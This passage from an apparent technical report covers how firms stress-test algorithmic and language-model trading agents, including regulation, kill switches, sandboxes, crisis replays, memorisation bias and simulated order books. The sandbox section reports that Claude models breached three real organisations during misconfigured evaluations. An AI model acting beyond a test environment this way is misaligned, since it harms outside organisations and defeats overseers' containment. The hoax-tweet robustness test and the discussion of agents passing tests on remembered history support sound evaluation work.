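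The broker has to retrain the model as well as remove the filter, because the model learned from filtered data and nobody knows how it will respond to wide spreads. The broker adds stressed markets to the training data, retrains the model and then has to rerun every scenario, including those the model passed. Suppose the model now sells 59 per cent by half time when volatility and impact both rise, but only 70 per cent, against a reference of 79, when volatility alone rises. The repair has made it too cautious, and the broker has to train it again. After several rounds, the model may fit the known scenarios without behaving well in general, and the hidden scenarios can reveal this.

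RTS 6 also requires the broker to test the model before every substantial update after release. In a February briefing to national supervisors, ESMA (2026), the EU's financial markets regulator, listed changes after which firms should consider retesting. They include new rules for price, timing or quantity, a different data feed, altered kill-switch logic and retrained machine-learning components.

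ESMA also warned that many small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested. If each monthly recalibration moves progress at half time by 1 point, the total shift could reach 12 points in a year. The broker will notice this only if it keeps comparing the model with the results from its approval.

### What the sandbox has to reproduce besides prices

In a live market, an order passes through the broker's systems and then the exchange's, and either can delay or refuse it. Suppose the exchange executes an order to sell 1,000 shares, but the confirmation takes three seconds to arrive. If the model treats the order as lost after two seconds and sends another, it sells 2,000 shares. A limit of 1,500 shares per order would not prevent this, because each order is below the limit. ESMA therefore expects firms to apply limits to the whole order as well as its pieces, and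 to check the running total so that a loop of repeated orders cannot sell more than the client wanted.

Stale data can be harder to notice than missing data. When a faulty feed repeats the same price, every measured return is zero, so realised volatility falls and the market appears calm. The sandbox should freeze the feed during a crash to test whether the model checks the age of each price.

A trading halt tests how the model manages its remaining time. A model on a fixed timetable that sells 60,000 shares evenly over five hours sells 200 a minute, so a ten-minute halt leaves it 2,000 shares behind. If it tries to catch up at once when trading resumes, its order will be almost three times the total buying interest of 700 shares in the stressed order book shown earlier.

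The firm's own limits can also change the result. RTS 6 requires price collars, which block orders outside set price limits, and maximums for the value, size and number of orders. It also requires a throttle that disables a system after a set number of repeated executions, until a designated staff member turns it back on. In a rapid fall, a collar meant for calm days may reject every sell order, and a model that keeps resending them will also reach the message limit. In a sandbox without these controls, the order would appear to finish on time, but in the live market the model would be left with unsold shares. ESMA also expects firms to test the controls themselves, including after a major change in market conditions that could make them ineffective.

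The firm needs a kill switch, a control outside the model that cancels its orders and stops it trading if everything else fails. RTS 6 requires firms to be able to cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders immediately and to identify the algorithm and the trader, desk or client responsible for each order. Cancelling orders does little good if the model can replace them a moment later, so the tester should operate the switch during a simulated crash, while message queues are full, and check that no new orders follow. The tester should also record how long the cancellations take and how many trades occur before they finish.

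Using the kill switch leaves the firm holding any shares the model has not yet sold. A model that follows the reference when volatility and impact both rise still holds about 26,000 shares halfway through the trading period. RTS 6 requires firms to have another way to manage such positions and to be able to shut a system down without causing disorderly trading.

Staff may also be too slow to use the switch. RTS 6 requires real-time alerts within five seconds of an event. During the 2010 flash crash, the E-Mini fell 1.7 per cent in 14 seconds, so an alert five seconds into the fall would have left a trader nine seconds to understand the problem and act.

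The sandbox needs its own test, because a broken barrier would let simulated orders reach the exchange. RTS 6 requires firms to test behaviour in an environment separate from the live one, which it defines as including order routing, market data, databases and risk controls. If a simulated sale enters the live record of positions, another of the firm's systems may treat the shares as sold. The tester can remove every password that works on live systems, then send an order for a dummy share, which some exchanges list for testing, and confirm that it does not get through. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had breached three real organisations during misconfigured cybersecurity evaluations, according to Anadolu Agency.

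### Shadow running and a small release

A model that passes its sandbox tests then runs in shadow mode. It receives live data and generates orders, which the firm records but does not send. The firm can check that live inputs resemble the simulated ones and compare the model's decisions with those of the version still trading.

A shadow run cannot show what the orders would have cost, because they have no market impact and nobody can be sure whether a limit order would have found a buyer. That depends partly on the orders ahead of it in the queue. The broker also has to give the model simulated trades. Otherwise all 60,000 shares would still be recorded as unsold as the deadline approached, and the model would try to sell faster and faster. If markets stay calm during the run, the broker learns nothing about how the model would act in a crash.

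The broker then lets the model trade real shares under tight limits. RTS 6 requires firms to set limits in advance on the number of instruments and venues, on positions, and on the price, value and number of orders. The broker might restrict the model to one company's shares on one exchange, and to 2,000 shares a day. At $100 a share, a fault that costs 5 per cent of the order's value would lose $10,000, compared with $300,000 on the full order. Small limits also contain losses from mistakes in the release itself, such as the one that cost Knight Capital, a US broker, more than $400 million in 2012. The *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025), by the UK financial regulator, the FCA, found that firms released algorithms slowly and in phases, with small pilot trades that they examined closely.

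However, a pilot provides little information about market impact. In the Almgren–Chriss model, the cost of temporary impact grows with the square of the order's size. Selling 2,000 shares instead of 60,000 over the same period therefore reduces that cost by a factor of 900, which may make it too small to distinguish from ordinary price movements. The broker should raise the limits in stages and compare the measured cost with the sandbox's prediction at each stage.

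A regulatory sandbox is more like this small release than like a simulation. In the FCA's scheme, opened in 2016, firms try out new products on real customers, on a limited scale and under the regulator's supervision. A product can go through the scheme without being tested in a simulated crash. Passing such a test in a firm's own sandbox does not give a model regulatory approval.

### Testing decisions and testing capacity

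RTS 6 requires a firm to test an algorithm before deploying or substantially updating it. The testing must ensure that the algorithm does not behave in unintended ways or contribute to disorderly trading, and that it continues to work effectively in stressed markets. This requirement covers the model's decisions, but the regulation does not define a stressed market or set a pass mark.

In the annual stress test, a firm must run its systems with twice the highest number of messages it sent and received in the previous six months, and with twice its highest trading volume from the same period. ESMA describes this as a test of capacity. For trading volume, it accepts a reasonable level of assurance, because simulating a trade from the order through post-trade processing is more complicated than generating messages.

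The broker's first model could easily have passed this test, because a system can handle every message and still sell much too fast when impact rises, as that model did. The rule may be too weak even as a test of capacity, since twice the peak of six quiet months could be less than the traffic on a crisis day. The regulation also refers to "market stresses" in general and requires firms to design tests that suit their trading, so the two volume tests are probably a minimum.

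The regulation also requires a person designated by senior management to authorise each deployment. Once a year, the risk management function must validate the firm's algorithms in a report that internal auditors check and senior managers approve. A firm that uses a vendor's model or test environment remains fully responsible for the testing.

RTS 6 exempts pure investment-decision algorithms from the testing requirements if people execute the resulting orders by non-automated means. A language model that suggests a share to a fund manager, who then phones a broker, would be exempt, for example. But according to ESMA, trading is still algorithmic if a computer sets the price, timing or quantity of an order and a person only approves it. The law firm Macfarlanes warned in *Algorithmic trading and artificial intelligence* that this reading could cover even seemingly basic automated order processing.

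Neither RTS 6 nor MiFID II, the directive behind it, specifically addresses AI. ESMA recommends that supervisors check how firms deal with AI in their annual validation, and it considers firms responsible for explaining how AI affects their algorithms' decisions. It also expects firms to consider the full range of signals a model could produce, including those from generative AI, when they set trading limits. This is sensible because language models' answers can vary from run to run. If an agent usually buys 2 per cent of a portfolio but proposes 30 per cent in one run out of 500, a limit based on its average behaviour would be of little use.

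The briefing is not binding, however. The EU's AI Act adds little for now because it does not class AI trading as a high-risk use. The list of high-risk uses is reviewed annually, though, so this could change.

### What supervisors found

The FCA reviewed ten principal trading firms, which trade with their own money, and found large differences in how they simulated stress. Some used historical crises, some used invented scenarios, and others combined the two. The best firms chose turbulent periods and added new ones soon after they occurred. Some firms ran unsophisticated simulations or did not appear to consider a wide range of market conditions.

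Poor records were another common problem. Some firms tested their algorithms but had no formal written testing procedure, and some had outdated policies or had not clearly documented what counted as a material change. Without that definition, a firm cannot reliably tell when a model needs retesting. Firms that used third-party algorithms relied on the vendor's simulations, and in some cases poorly understood how the vendor had developed them. Some firms looked for market abuse mainly after trading instead of during testing.

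The FCA mostly wrote of "some" or "many" firms, so these findings are more useful for identifying weaknesses than for measuring how common they are. It worked from documents, data requests and meetings, and did not report running the algorithms itself. It found adequate pre-trade controls at all ten firms. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), its reply to a freedom-of-information request, confirmed that the FCA had required two of the firms to provide attestations, which are formal statements about the necessary improvements.

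National supervisors examined firms' pre-trade controls in 2024, in response to a flash crash in Nordic markets two years earlier. ESMA found that most firms had such controls, but that their practices often differed and were not always robust. A limit that works on an ordinary day may therefore be wrong for a crash, which is another reason to include the firm's real settings in the sandbox.

### Rules in the United States and India

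US securities rules focus on stopping bad orders before they reach an exchange. The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5 in November 2010, six months after the flash crash. It requires brokers with market access to block orders that exceed preset credit or capital limits or appear to be erroneous. Brokers must also review these controls at least once a year, but the rule does not require them to simulate a crash. In 2015, FINRA, the industry body that oversees US brokers, recommended that firms test trading software before using it, but did not make this a new rule.

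In April 2026, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) replaced a 2011 text on the models US banks use. The new version, *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*, describes testing as a core part of model development. Under it, banks should generally validate a model before first using it. If an urgent business need prevents this, they should consider limiting the model's use or monitoring it more closely. The guidance is not enforceable, and supervisors will not criticise a bank merely for departing from it.

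The Federal Reserve's guidance also leaves out many of the systems that a trading test might cover. It excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing rapidly, which rules out a language-model trading agent. It also excludes fixed rules with no basis in statistical, economic or financial theory, which probably describes the 9 per cent rule of 2010. It does cover a supervised forecaster at a large bank. Banks are still expected to choose suitable controls for excluded systems. The OCC, another US bank regulator, announced in *Model Risk Management* (2026) that it plans to ask for information on how banks use AI, including agents.

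India's securities regulator, SEBI, proposed more specific rules for AI in a June 2025 consultation paper. It suggested that firms test AI models before deployment in an environment separate from live systems, under both stressed and unstressed market conditions. It also suggested shadow testing with live traffic, a step that is not in RTS 6.

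## Replaying past crises

A replay gives a model the recorded prices, orders and news of a real crisis in the sequence they arrived. The tester does not have to guess how a crash unfolds, and can put two versions of a model through the same events. However, the recorded traders do not react to the model's orders, and a language model's training data may include accounts of the crisis.

### Building a replay

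The tester first chooses the window, which has to begin well before the crash to provide a calm period for comparison and enough data for slow indicators such as a 200-day average. The end date can determine whether a strategy appears to succeed. Wang (2026), in *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*, replayed the 2020 pandemic crash with language-model agents that sold most of their shares on the way down and bought them back late. This would look prudent in a window ending at the low on 23 March, but it looks costly in one that runs into the summer.

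The assets should also be chosen from a list that dates from the start of the replayed period, because today's large companies are the ones that did well. Wang's portfolio of 56 large US companies, picked from today's list and held in equal amounts, returned 40.1 per cent in 2020, against 17.2 per cent for a fund that tracks the S&P 500. A replay of 2008 that used today's list would omit Lehman Brothers, the kind of holding that tests a risk limit.

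To test an execution model, the tester also has to rebuild the order book. Exchanges sell records of every order that was added, cancelled or executed. The tester starts from a snapshot of the book and applies these records one at a time. If buyers want 200 shares at $99.99 and the next record is a cancellation of 150, 50 remain. One missing record can make the book wrong from then on, so the tester should check the rebuilt book against later snapshots.

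At each step of a replay, the model may see only what traders knew at the time. A headline from 16:05 has the same date as the 16:00 closing price, so a replay that matches news to prices by date lets the model trade at the closing price on news published five minutes later. Wang measured the effect with a simple rule that buys a share for one day after good earnings news and bets against it after bad news. The rule earned 0.32 per cent per trade when Wang matched headlines to prices by date, but lost 0.07 per cent when Wang released each headline at its publication minute and traded at the next opening price.

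Such leaks are easy to miss in the code, but a tester can look for them by replacing all prices and news after a chosen day with random data. If this changes anything the model saw up to that day, the replay is leaking. Wang planted 48 leaks in recorded runs, and this check caught all of them when it used days on which the agents traded. When it used days at fixed points in the window, it missed every one-day leak in the 2026 data.

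Finally, the tester has to estimate which orders would have traded, and at what price. For market orders, the replay has to track how much of the recorded book the model has already traded against, or the model can sell to the same buyer twice. Limit orders are harder because whether they trade depends on their place in the queue. Suppose a model's order has 500 shares ahead of it. 400 of them trade, and then someone cancels 100 shares at the same price. The model's order is now first in line if the canceled shares were ahead of it, but still has 100 shares in front if they were behind it. When the data don't show where the canceled shares were, the tester should report both results.

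Daily prices don't show the order book, so a replay that uses them has to estimate trading costs with a formula. Wang charges 0.05 per cent plus a tenth of the overnight price gap, and adds an impact term equal to daily volatility times the square root of the order's share of average daily volume. No order may exceed 1 per cent of that volume. Trading therefore costs more in a crisis. For an order at the limit, the impact term rises from 0.1 per cent when daily volatility is 1 per cent to 0.5 per cent when it is 5 per cent.

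### Making history harsher

To simulate a crisis worse than any on record, a firm can alter the recorded market data. But each alteration breaks some of the stylised facts, which are statistical regularities of real markets such as frequent extreme returns and clustered volatility.

| Alteration | Example | What it breaks |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling returns | Double every price move | The link between price moves and recorded volume, spreads and halts |
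| Widening spreads | Triple the gap between buyers and sellers | Recorded trades now fall at prices nobody was offering |
| Removing depth | Delete 80 per cent of waiting orders | Recorded trades are larger than the book could fill |
| Splicing episodes | Put March 2020 straight after a calm month of 2017 | The gradual build-up of volatility, and averages that span the join |
| Resampling blocks | Draw ten-day stretches at random | Trends and clusters longer than a block |

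Doubling the returns from a past crisis turns a 5 per cent daily fall in the S&P 500 into a 10 per cent fall. US exchanges normally halt all share trading for 15 minutes after a 7 per cent fall, but the replay continues to send the recorded orders. Tripling a 40 per cent fall gives a share an impossible loss of 120 per cent. Tripling the logarithm of the return avoids this and gives a fall of 78 per cent. Scaling also enlarges the recovery, so a model that never sells may still look good at the end. If the tester scales every asset equally, their correlations stay the same, so the test cannot show what happens when a hedge fails.

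Removing depth makes the model's orders more expensive but doesn't change anyone else's trades. In the calm order book from the first section, a sale of 600 shares pushed the best buying price down to $99.97. With 80 per cent of the buyers' orders gone, only 200 shares remain, so the same sale would use up all three levels, but the recording still shows $99.97 as the next price.

Resampling creates many new paths from one history. The tester cuts the recorded returns into blocks, draws blocks at random with replacement and joins them into a new series, using the same dates for every asset to preserve their correlations. Suppose a history has 100 blocks of ten trading days, one of which contains the crash. A one-year path of 25 blocks has a 22 per cent chance (1 − 0.99²⁵) of including the crash at least once, and about a 3 per cent chance of including it at least twice. The method can produce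 two crashes in a year, but never a day worse than the worst on record. Shorter blocks destroy more of the volatility clustering, and longer blocks produce paths that mostly copy the original.

If a tester changes the prices in a replayed crisis, the news text given to a language-model agent has to change to match. If the tester doubles a fall but the headline still gives the original figure, the result shows how the agent handles contradictory data rather than how it handles a larger fall.

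### How agents behaved in recorded markets

Wang's study gives the most direct comparison of market regimes. It tested six models from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Meta in 91 runs covering the 2020 crash and rebound, the 2022 bear market and the 2026 rally. In runs that hid company names and dates, the agents held 69 per cent of their money in shares at the peak on 19 February 2020, 14 per cent at the low and 42 per cent at the end of June. News apparently had little to do with these changes. In a smaller comparison using two of the models, agents with headlines lost 16.6 per cent between the peak and the low, and agents without them lost 15.9 per cent, a difference well within chance.

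This stress response is large, but there is no way to tell whether it is drift, because the prompt gave the agents no policy on risk. A separate experiment with GPT-5.6 Luna shows how a replay could test such a policy. An instruction to hold at least 30 per cent in cash in uncertain or "risk-off" markets lowered the share of money in stocks by 30.3 percentage points on average, with a reduction in all six pairs of runs. Pairing matters because two runs of the same model that differed only in their random seed had returns 5.2 points apart on average.

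Other studies cover less varied markets than they seem to. In *TRUSTTRADE*, Li, Gonsalves and colleagues (2026) diagnosed unstable trading decisions across what they call three market regimes of early 2024, but these are three shares (Apple, Alphabet and Nvidia) in a single quarter. In *Evaluating LLM Trading Agents*, a review of 18 studies, Xu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out that different trends within the same interval reflect differences between assets, not between periods.

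The TrustTrade experiments are more useful as evidence about how decisions form. Language-model agents and 19 Harvard students and faculty members worked through prices, company accounts, news and social-media sentiment in stages, giving a provisional decision at each stage. The people mostly kept their early decisions, while the agents often reversed theirs at the end. The researchers then had several models gather reports independently and kept the claims the models agreed on. Decisions became more consistent and the average return rose from about 10 to 26 per cent, but the largest fall from a peak also grew, from about 3 to 8 per cent, so more consistent decisions do not necessarily make an agent safer. The experiments did not measure stress responses or drift.

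The same quarter has made other systems look better than they are. According to *Toward Reliable Evaluation of LLM-Based Financial Multi-Agent Systems* (2026), the reported Sharpe ratios for TradingAgents, a widely copied design, were 5.60 to 8.21 from January to March 2024, when the shares it traded were rallying. The Sharpe ratio is the average return above that of cash, divided by volatility. The paper describes these values as consistent with following a trend in a good market.

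A third study, *Behavioral Consistency Validation for LLM Agents* (Li, Wan and colleagues, 2026), tested whether agents change their trading style for the reasons behavioural finance predicts. It ran 32 agents on each of four models (GPT-4o-mini, DeepSeek-Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and Qwen2.5-72B), trading five S&P 500 stocks through 253 trading days of 2024. Half the agents started as technical traders, who follow price patterns, and half as fundamental traders, who study company accounts. Each agent could switch styles every ten days, and a counterfactual ledger recorded what it would have earned in the other style.

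The prompts assigned each of four traits to half of the 32 agents: loss aversion (reluctance to change after losses), herding (a tendency to follow the majority), sensitivity to missed gains, and attention to gaps between price and value. For each trait, the researchers scored how well each agent's switches fitted the theory, then compared the 16 agents that had the trait with the 16 that did not. In GPT-4o-mini, agents with loss aversion scored higher than those without it in 214 of the 256 possible pairs, counting ties as half (p = 0.0003). The effect of loss aversion was significant in all four models. Herding had a significant effect only in Qwen and sensitivity to missed gains only in GPT-4o-mini, both at p = 0.04, while attention to value had none in any model. Simple rule-based agents showed all four effects, so the test could detect them.

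The evidence is weaker than this suggests. With 16 tests, the two results at p = 0.04 are not significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction. The loss-aversion score also treats any fall in return from one ten-day block to the next as a loss, so an agent that earns 5 per cent and then 3 per cent is scored as loss-averse if it keeps its style, even though it lost nothing. The study mainly shows that an instruction in the prompt may fail to shape an agent's decisions, which matters for mandates. It does not show whether an agent that follows its instructions at first still does so months later. The counterfactual ledger would suit a test of such drift, because it records what a different policy would have earned on the same days.

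### When the model remembers the crisis

A model can have look-ahead bias even when prices and news are correctly dated, if it already learned the outcome of the crisis in training. *Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* (2026) calls this parametric look-ahead bias, because the model stores what it has learned in its parameters.

Language models can reproduce much of the market history from their training period. *Look-Ahead-Bench* (2026) cites tests in which GPT-4o recalled closing levels of the S&P 500 to within 1 per cent for dates in its training period, but its errors grew sharply for later dates. Wang asked GPT-5.6 Luna how individual shares had moved over 20-day windows of 2022, without giving it any data. Its answers had a rank correlation of 0.69 with the real moves (1 would be a perfect ranking), compared with 0.25 for windows after its training ended.

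An agent's memory of a past crisis can make it look safer in a test than it is. In April 2013, hackers took over the Associated Press's Twitter account and falsely reported that explosions at the White House had injured Barack Obama. US share prices fell for a few minutes. In *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?*, Wang and Saxena (2026) gave the tweet to Gemini 3.5 Flash as part of FARSIGHT, their assessment of trading agents' robustness and security. Gemini sold in 28 per cent of decisions with the original wording, and in 96 per cent when they replaced "Barack Obama" with "the President".

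Of the 116 replies to the original tweet that did not contain a decision to sell, 98 mentioned the 2013 hack or called the report a hoax. Some of these may reflect ordinary reasoning, since a model could infer from Obama having left office in 2017 that the news was old. A firm that replayed only the original tweet would have concluded that Gemini usually does not sell on such hoaxes, even though Gemini sold on almost the same claim when one name was changed.

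Researchers disagree about how much memory affects ordinary trading. In *Profit Mirage*, Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) ran five published agent designs on GPT-4o, whose training data end in October 2023. They compared the middle of 2021 with the second half of 2024; the market rose by about 13 per cent in each period. The agents' Sharpe ratios were 51 to 62 per cent lower in the later period. However, periods with similar returns can still differ in volatility or in which shares did well, and Xu and colleagues warn that such a decline is not enough on its own to identify memorisation.

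In a second test, *Profit Mirage* altered news, prices and company figures around important events of 2022 and 2023. Between 69 and 82 per cent of the agents' predictions did not change. The paper treats this as proof that the agents were recalling the past, but an agent that always makes the same prediction would score 100 per cent without remembering anything.

Wang, by contrast, found that showing GPT-5.6 Luna the real names did not improve its forecasts but did change how much risk it took. Familiar names seem to have made the model take more risk in general, whatever it remembered about the outcome. In the 2020 replay, its average return was 14.4 per cent with names and 0.9 per cent without, over six runs each, which may reflect memory of the rebound. But the named runs were also more exposed to the market in 2022, when this cost them money, and in 2026, most of which came after the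 model's training.

### Remedies and their costs

The cleanest remedy is to test only on dates after the model's training ended, but that period is short and may not contain a crisis. For example, TrustTrade's test ran from 1 January to 18 February 2026, seven weeks without a market crash. Each new model also moves the start date forward, and the firm must rely on the vendor's statement of when training ended. A firm could instead use a model trained only on text from before the crisis, but it would then be testing a different model from the one it plans to deploy.

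Testers can keep using old crises by hiding identifying details. In Wang's blind runs, the software replaced company names with codes such as S01 and dates with day numbers, rescaled prices to start at 100, and masked well-known people and products in headlines. *Agentic Trading* (2026), a survey of the field, describes such masking as a separate test condition. But a sudden fall of a third followed by a rapid recovery may identify 2020 even without names, and *Look-Ahead-Bench* cites evidence that leakage can persist without explicit dates and grows with model size. Masking also removes information the agent would normally use. In 43 pairs of runs, the named version's market beta, the average percentage move in the portfolio for each 1 per cent move in the market, was 0.21 higher than the blind version's. The blind agent therefore takes less market risk than the one a customer would get.

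Altering the facts of a past crisis keeps the story readable but makes a remembered answer less useful to the agent. The tester can move a bank failure to another country, change the figures or reverse the outcome. The new facts must agree across every headline, price and company report, and the reference policy may have to change with them. It also helps to run the original. In the Gemini example, the two versions differ by 68 percentage points, a rough measure of how much the agent's restraint depended on recognising the event.

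*Summoning the Oracle to Slay It* proposes to correct the model's output instead. A prompt draws out what the model has memorized about the period, and the software subtracts that influence from the scores used to pick the model's next word. This avoids retraining, but it changes the model under test and needs access to those scores, which many commercial services do not fully provide.

Asking a model what it remembers can reveal that it knows about a past crisis, but is a poor way to rule that out. Xu and colleagues note that failing to recall a fact does not show that the model lacks it.

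### Few crises, many attempts

Even without contamination, a firm has few crises to replay. It can run an agent through March 2020 a thousand times with different seeds and learn how much the agent's behavior varies by chance, but all those runs test it on a single crisis. Many studies do not include even one. In the review by Xu and colleagues, ten papers used real prices and gave complete dates, and eight of those had no continuous test as long as a year. According to the review's text, four papers gave separate results for different market periods, but six are marked in its table.

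Because there are so few past crises, repeatedly adjusting a model can easily overfit it to them. If a bad configuration has a 5 per cent chance of passing the whole set by luck, a team that tries 50 of them has a 92 per cent chance of finding at least one that passes, if the results are independent. The team therefore has to record every configuration it tried, including those it abandoned.

One way to measure the problem is the probability of backtest overfitting. The tester divides the history into equal blocks, picks the configuration that performs best on half of them and finds its rank on the other half. The tester repeats this for every possible split, and six crises can be split in 20 ways. If the winner ranks below the median in ten of them, picking it was no better than choosing at random. Six events allow only a rough estimate, but none of the evaluations in the review appears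 to have applied this or any other correction for multiple attempts.

A simpler safeguard is to include a real crisis among the hidden scenarios. It should differ in kind from the others. If the rest are sudden crashes, for example, it could be a slow bear market. Once the team changes the model in response to the result, that crisis becomes part of the development data, and the next version has to be tested on a different one.

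Replay is better than simulation for models that only make recommendations or trade in small amounts. A recording contains the real links between hundreds of assets, confused early news reports, and data faults that a simulator's designer might not think to include. Prices also stay the same whatever the model does, so two versions face the same market throughout, and a tester can compare each decision by first giving both versions the same holdings. Fixed prices are replay's main weakness for testing large orders, which would move prices in a real market.

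## Simulated order books that react to the model

Suppose a model sells 1,000 shares into a book where buyers want 300 at $99.99, 300 at $99.98 and 400 at $99.97. The sale fills all three orders at an average of $99.979 a share. A minute later the model sells another 1,000 shares. In a test that replays snapshots of a recorded book, the next snapshot contains the same orders, so the model gets the same price. In a reactive simulator, the filled orders are gone, and the model can sell only if simulated traders have posted new ones. If the new orders are for 300 shares at $99.95, 300 at $99.93 and 400 at $99.90, the second sale averages $99.924 a share. Measured against the original midpoint of $100.00, that sale costs $76 in the reactive simulator, compared with $21 in the replay.

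Even if a replay deletes the buy orders that the model has already filled, the other traders in it don't react to the model's sale by selling in alarm or buying at a price that looks low. *Bridging the Reality Gap in Limit Order Book Simulation* (2026), which has an author at the trading firm Jump Trading, warns that a simulator that leaves out the user's own effect on the market overstates profits and understates risk.

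In *How to Evaluate Trading Strategies*, Balch, Mahfouz and colleagues (2019) compared replay with an interactive market using ABIDES, an open-source simulator in which the exchange and every trader are separate software agents. For the replay, one agent sent an hour of recorded orders to the exchange while another placed a single market order twice the size of the best quote. They ran this 100 times with buy orders and 100 times with sell orders, then tried orders from half to ten times the size of the best quote. For the interactive market, they replaced the recording with hundreds of simple trading agents that acted on noisy estimates of the share's value.

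They concluded that replaying historical data and simulating an interactive market can each expose flaws that the other conceals. A strategy tuned on replays may learn to exploit price patterns that would disappear if other traders reacted to it, so its results may be too good. Simulated traders in an interactive market do react, but it is unclear whether they react as real traders would. Later simulators are mostly attempts to make these reactions more realistic, either by writing better rules for the simulated traders or by learning their behaviour from order data.

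### Building a market from agents

An agent-based simulator starts with a matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers by price and then by time of arrival. Its designer has to decide how the engine handles cases that rarely occur on a calm day. In *CrashGym* (2026), a simulator of market crashes for language-model agents, an urgent order is a limit order priced 100 ticks (the smallest price steps) beyond the best opposing quote, and the engine cancels whatever does not trade at once. If one side of the book is empty, the engine uses the quotes from the last moment when both sides had them. With a tick of one cent, no single sale could trade more than a dollar below the best buying price, so the simulator would not reproduce the one-penny trades of May 2010.

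The simulator also needs a clock that delivers each message after a delay. For *When Quotes Crumble*, Xu, Bohne and colleagues (2026) built a market in ABIDES where the market maker's messages take 100 microseconds and those of the other main groups take a millisecond. The market maker can therefore often cancel a quote before a slower order reaches it. A tester should give the model the same delay it will have in live trading. Otherwise, the model will trade against quotes that would already be gone in the live market.

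The designer then adds the traders. The *When Quotes Crumble* market has 256 of them in its basic version:

- 150 noise traders send market orders in random directions, mostly near the open and the close.
- 100 value traders each receive a private estimate of the share's true value, with a typical error of 10 cents. They offer to buy below it and sell above it, which pulls the price back towards that value.
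- Five momentum traders compare a short average of recent prices with a longer one and follow the trend, which pushes the price away from its value.
- One market maker posts orders at ten prices on each side of the book and keeps replacing them.

The market maker creates the stress. It normally splits its orders equally between buying and selling, but each time it acts, there is a 5 per cent chance that it picks a new split at random, with 10 to 90 per cent on the selling side, and keeps it for a second. If it posts 1,000 shares in total, its buy orders can shrink from 500 shares to 100, and the best bid may then fall by several ticks even though the share's value has not changed.

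An execution model should usually wait if buyers have stepped back for a moment and sell if they have learned bad news. In live data nobody can be sure which has happened, but in the simulator the tester knows and can judge whether the model was right. Xu, Bohne and colleagues used this knowledge to train a detector whose only input is the order book. It ranked a real withdrawal above a false alarm 91 per cent of the time, against 67 per cent for a fixed rule. Training and testing both took place in simulated markets, so the figures do not show how well the detector would work on a real exchange. The stress is also mild. Each withdrawal lasts about a second, and in the falling market the share's value drifts down by 10 cents an hour, or 65 cents over the session.

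*Behavioral Prior Elicitation via LLM for Heterogeneous-Agent Bitcoin Flash-Crash Simulation* (Pham, Ngo and colleagues, 2026) aims to simulate full crashes. Its Bitcoin futures market has 100 agents and moves in steps of a tenth of a second. The agents include noise traders, momentum traders, contrarians and market makers. The contrarians buy after deep falls, which drives the recovery. Each market maker cancels its quotes and stops trading when recent volatility exceeds its own threshold.

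Such thresholds can turn one sale into a crash. Suppose five market makers each want to buy 200 shares, and they withdraw when volatility reaches 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6 per cent respectively. A model's sale lifts volatility from 0.15 to 0.25 per cent, so one market maker withdraws and demand falls from 1,000 shares to 800. A second sale of the same size moves the price more than the first did and lifts volatility to 0.35 per cent, so another market maker withdraws. If the model had sold more slowly, volatility might never have reached the first threshold.

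### Calibration and the shock

Before a test, the designer has to calibrate the simulator, which means choosing its settings so that it resembles a real market. The usual method minimizes

D(Φ(M(θ)), Φ(x))

where θ stands for the settings, such as the number of momentum traders, M(θ) is the simulated market, x is the recorded one, Φ reduces each market to a set of statistics, such as spreads and depth, and D measures how far these statistics differ. The program tries one θ after another and simulates the whole period each time. According to Zhong, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *EvoMarket*, calibrating one share for one day in this way can take about 155 hours on a 40-core machine. For the 2,000 or so shares listed in Shenzhen, that would be about 35 years.

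Their own simulator, EvoMarket, calibrates itself in a single run. At regular checkpoints it compares the simulated book with the recorded one, treats any difference as missing orders and makes some of its agents send them. Calibrating an hour of trading takes about 12 seconds, and the typical price error is below a tenth of a yuan. EvoMarket can also simulate many shares at once, as well as opening auctions and daily price limits, whereas Zhong and colleagues describe ABIDES as designed for one share within one day. If the corrections stayed on during a stress test, however, the simulator would treat the model's effect on the price as an error and remove it, which would turn the simulator back into a replay, so the tester should switch them off before the model's first order.

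Order-book records detailed enough for calibration are rarely available for Bitcoin crashes. Pham and colleagues instead collected 66 sharp falls from June 2020 to December 2024 and gave statistics about them to a small language model, Mistral-7B, which proposed ranges for how each kind of trader might behave. The simulator then drew its settings from those ranges. Of 500 runs, 17.6 per cent produced a crash, compared with 0.8 per cent when settings were drawn from broad ranges and 15.2 per cent when they were taken from earlier research. The gap between 17.6 and 15.2 per cent is about one standard error, so the language model's settings did no better on this measure than those from earlier research. The target was also easy to hit, since any crash rate from 5 to 40 per cent counted as realistic.

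The tester can then trigger the crisis in several ways, and the model's best response depends on which one is used. If the true value of the share drops, the fall reflects real news and the model should not count on a recovery. If the market makers leave while the value stays the same, the price should recover, so the model does better by waiting. A large seller tests whether the model joins a rush that is already under way. Wang and Saxena used one in their FARSIGHT market, where each share sold moves the price up to five times as far when volatility is high.

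Running every scenario with and without the model, from the same seeds, shows how the model affects the market, which no replay can show. If the market crashes in 18 per cent of runs without the model and in 30 per cent with it, the model is making crashes more likely, even if its own losses are small.

### Simulators that learn from real orders

A generative simulator predicts the next order much as a language model predicts the next word, without written rules for its traders. Two recent examples are TradeFM, from J.P. Morgan, and M3, from researchers in China.

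In *TradeFM*, Kawawa-Beaudan, Sood and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same name on 10.7 billion tokens from US shares. The model describes each order by five features: the time since the previous one, the distance of its price from the current mid-price, its size, whether it is a new order or a cancellation, and whether it is to buy or sell. The first three features each have 16 bins and the other two have two values each, so there are 16 × 16 × 16 × 2 × 2 = 16,384 possible orders. The model's inputs are up to 1,024 past events, the share's usual liquidity and how far the price has moved since the open, but not the order book.

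In *M3*, Zhang, Ma and colleagues (2026) trained a model of the same name on 31.9 billion orders in 800 Chinese shares, from January 2024 to November 2025. One network turns each order into one of 32,768 learned codes. A second predicts the next code from the preceding ones and a single snapshot, taken at the start, of the ten best prices on each side of the order book.

Generation then runs in a loop:

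1. The generator gives a probability to every possible next order.
2. The software draws one at random according to these probabilities.
3. A matching engine executes the order and updates the book and the mid-price.
4. The order joins the history from which the generator predicts the next one.

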